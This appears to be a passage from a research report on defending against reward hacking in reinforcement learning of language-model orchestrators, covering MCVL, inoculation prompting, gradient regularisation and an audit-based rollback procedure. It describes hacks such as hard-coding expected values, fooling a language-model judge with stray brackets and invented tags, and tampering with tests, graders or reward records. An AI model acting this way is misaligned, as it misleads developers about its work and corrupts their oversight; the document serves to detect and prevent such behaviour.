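The search for faults could carry over from debate to a deterministic verifier. To expose the 29-day February, a critic could propose an order placed on 26 February 2023 with five days' delivery. The grader would run the patch on that order and compare the result with a calendar library's. The critic would be rewarded only if the patch gave the wrong date, so bold text wouldn't help it. Code-A1 trains a model to write tests that expose faults in a similar way, but neither debate study tried this.

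### Checking experience before learning from it

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) presents MCVL, a method that tests the effect of a new experience before the agent learns from it. It is designed for agents that store past actions and rewards and learn from them repeatedly. When an action brings a surprising reward, MCVL trains two temporary copies of the agent, one with the new experience and one without. It scores both copies with the agent's current estimate of future reward, and discards the experience if the copy that learned from it scores lower.

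In one grid world, an agent should push a box upwards, but a faulty cell gives a reward of +5 for a move that sends the box down. A temporary copy of the agent trained on that reward spends its time on the faulty cell and scores worse, so the agent itself never learns from the reward. Across four grid worlds and three simulated robots, MCVL performed about as well as agents trained on the true reward. Discarding suspicious experiences worked better than penalising them. Penalties also kept the temporary copies from learning the hack, so the comparison no longer revealed it.

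MCVL needs some initial experience without hacks, and did no better than ordinary training when it had none. It also fails if the agent's estimate already favours the hack. On the robot tasks, training took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long. The slowdown would probably be far greater for an orchestrator, because each check would require two short training runs of a language model, followed by new attempts with workers. Making the comparison once per suspicious batch and auditing the two resulting models would take less compute. No one appears to have tried this on an orchestrator.

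### Methods without a detector

In inoculation prompting, developers tell the model during training that the hack is allowed, and remove that instruction after training. They hope the model learns to hack when told to rather than by default. The technique adds almost nothing to the cost of training.

In *Steering RL Training*, changing the training prompt gave modest protection against reward hacking, but results varied widely. Some runs ended with little hacking, while others learned the hack almost completely. The most protective prompt described the loophole and told the model that its sole objective was to pass the tests, but it also harmed coding performance the most. A developer can write such a prompt only for a loophole they already know about, and it would usually be better to close that loophole.

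Ward and colleagues found that inoculation reduced hacking less than GRAFT did when every puzzle had a loophole, but just as much when only half did. Inoculation may be more useful for keeping misbehaviour from spreading to other tasks. *Steering RL Training* cites work by Anthropic in which inoculation prevented reward hacking from causing wider misalignment in a larger model. An orchestrator, though, could pass on its permission to hack in its instructions to workers, so the developer would have to expect real attempts at tampering throughout the run.

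Gradient regularisation needs no description of the hack. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, start from the idea that many hacks sit on narrow peaks, where a slight change to the policy loses much of the reward. They train the policy to maximise

average reward − γ × ‖gradient‖²

The gradient measures how steeply the reward changes with the parameters, and γ sets the strength of the penalty on steepness. To apply the penalty, the training program calculates the gradient, shifts the parameters slightly along it, and calculates the gradient again. In one experiment, this raised the time for an update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, but generating the answers took 7.4 seconds, so the total time grew by about 1%.

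The table gives accuracy on school maths problems after training.

| Reward and model size | No regularisation | Drift penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact rules, 0.5 billion | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Exact rules, 1.5 billion | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Language-model judge, 0.5 billion | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Language-model judge, 1.5 billion | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

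The large gains came with the judge, which the unregularised models fooled with stray brackets and invented tags. With exact rules, the problem was that models focused too much on the reward for correct formatting, and the gains were smaller. The experiments didn't include a rule that accepts wrong answers. Ackermann and colleagues warn that their method could favour a wrong answer on a broad, flat peak. A habit of hard-coding expected values might sit on such a peak, since it passes the tests for many bugs and still works when the wording of the plan changes.

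They also found that the gradient grew sharply as hacking began under the judge. A sudden rise is easy to check for and is a reason to order an audit. But hacking can occur without one, just as it can when the rest of the training record shows no warning signs.

### When to continue, repair, go back or discard

OpenAI now monitors every reinforcement learning run of its most capable models, according to *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026). Developers who monitor their runs this way still have to decide what to do after an alarm. The procedure below is inferred from the failures described in this and earlier sections, and none of the studies tested it as a whole.

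At each saved checkpoint, the shop audits 100 randomly chosen accepted patches. It estimates correctness from acceptance and the hacked share, then works through these rules in order:

1. Discard the run if the orchestrator repeatedly damages checks on work that earns no reward, or if no checkpoint is free of a serious hack.
2. If an agent has changed the shared tests, the grader or the reward record, stop, restore the originals and rescore the saved results. Return to the last checkpoint before the change.
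3. If correctness has clearly fallen, return to a checkpoint from before the hack spread, repair the verifier and resume.
4. If correctness is holding up but one trick is spreading, repair the verifier and resume from the current checkpoint.
5. Otherwise, continue.

Suppose the audits give these results:

| Step | Acceptance | Hacked share | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 8% | 46% |
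| 200 | 62% | 10% | 56% |
| 300 | 74% | 24% | 56% |
| 400 | 88% | 55% | 40% |

At step 200, the shop should continue training because correctness has risen and the change from 8 to 10 errors in 100 patches could be chance. The jump to 24 at step 300 is about 2.7 times its standard error, so it is probably not chance. If most of the new errors are hard-coded dates, the shop should add tests with other delivery times, check those tests against saved correct and wrong patches, and resume from step 300.

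Resuming training works only if the policy still solves some tasks honestly. Once the repaired tests reject the trick, a group in which every attempt uses it scores all 0s, and the policy learns nothing from it. If all bugs are equally hard and 56% of attempts are correct, nearly every group of eight contains a correct attempt. If only 2% are correct, about 15% of groups do. The shop should check the share of correct attempts for each kind of bug, because a high average can hide bugs on which the orchestrator always cheats.

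If the shop discovers the problem only at step 400, it should go back to step 200. Step 400 would look like the best checkpoint on the reward curve, so the shop has to use the audits to choose. Going back without a repair would achieve little, since in every unprotected run in *Steering RL Training*, the model found the same loophole within about 100 steps.

If the gaps are too varied to close with a few tests, the shop could resume training with a monitor. It could use a penalty if the monitor catches most hacks and rarely flags honest work, or GRAFT if the monitor probably has blind spots. The audits should remain separate from the monitor and never affect the reward. The shop should pause again if the monitor starts to miss hacks that the audits find, or if screening removes more than about half of the attempts.

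Discarding a run is expensive, and a high rate of hacking alone doesn't justify it if an earlier checkpoint is sound. The developer should discard the run if the orchestrator repeatedly does damage in work that isn't scored. A better verifier only removes the reward for hacking, so it is unlikely to stop damage that never earned a reward. The developer should also discard the run if it can't establish which results a tampered verifier scored, because it then can't tell which checkpoints were trained on false rewards.
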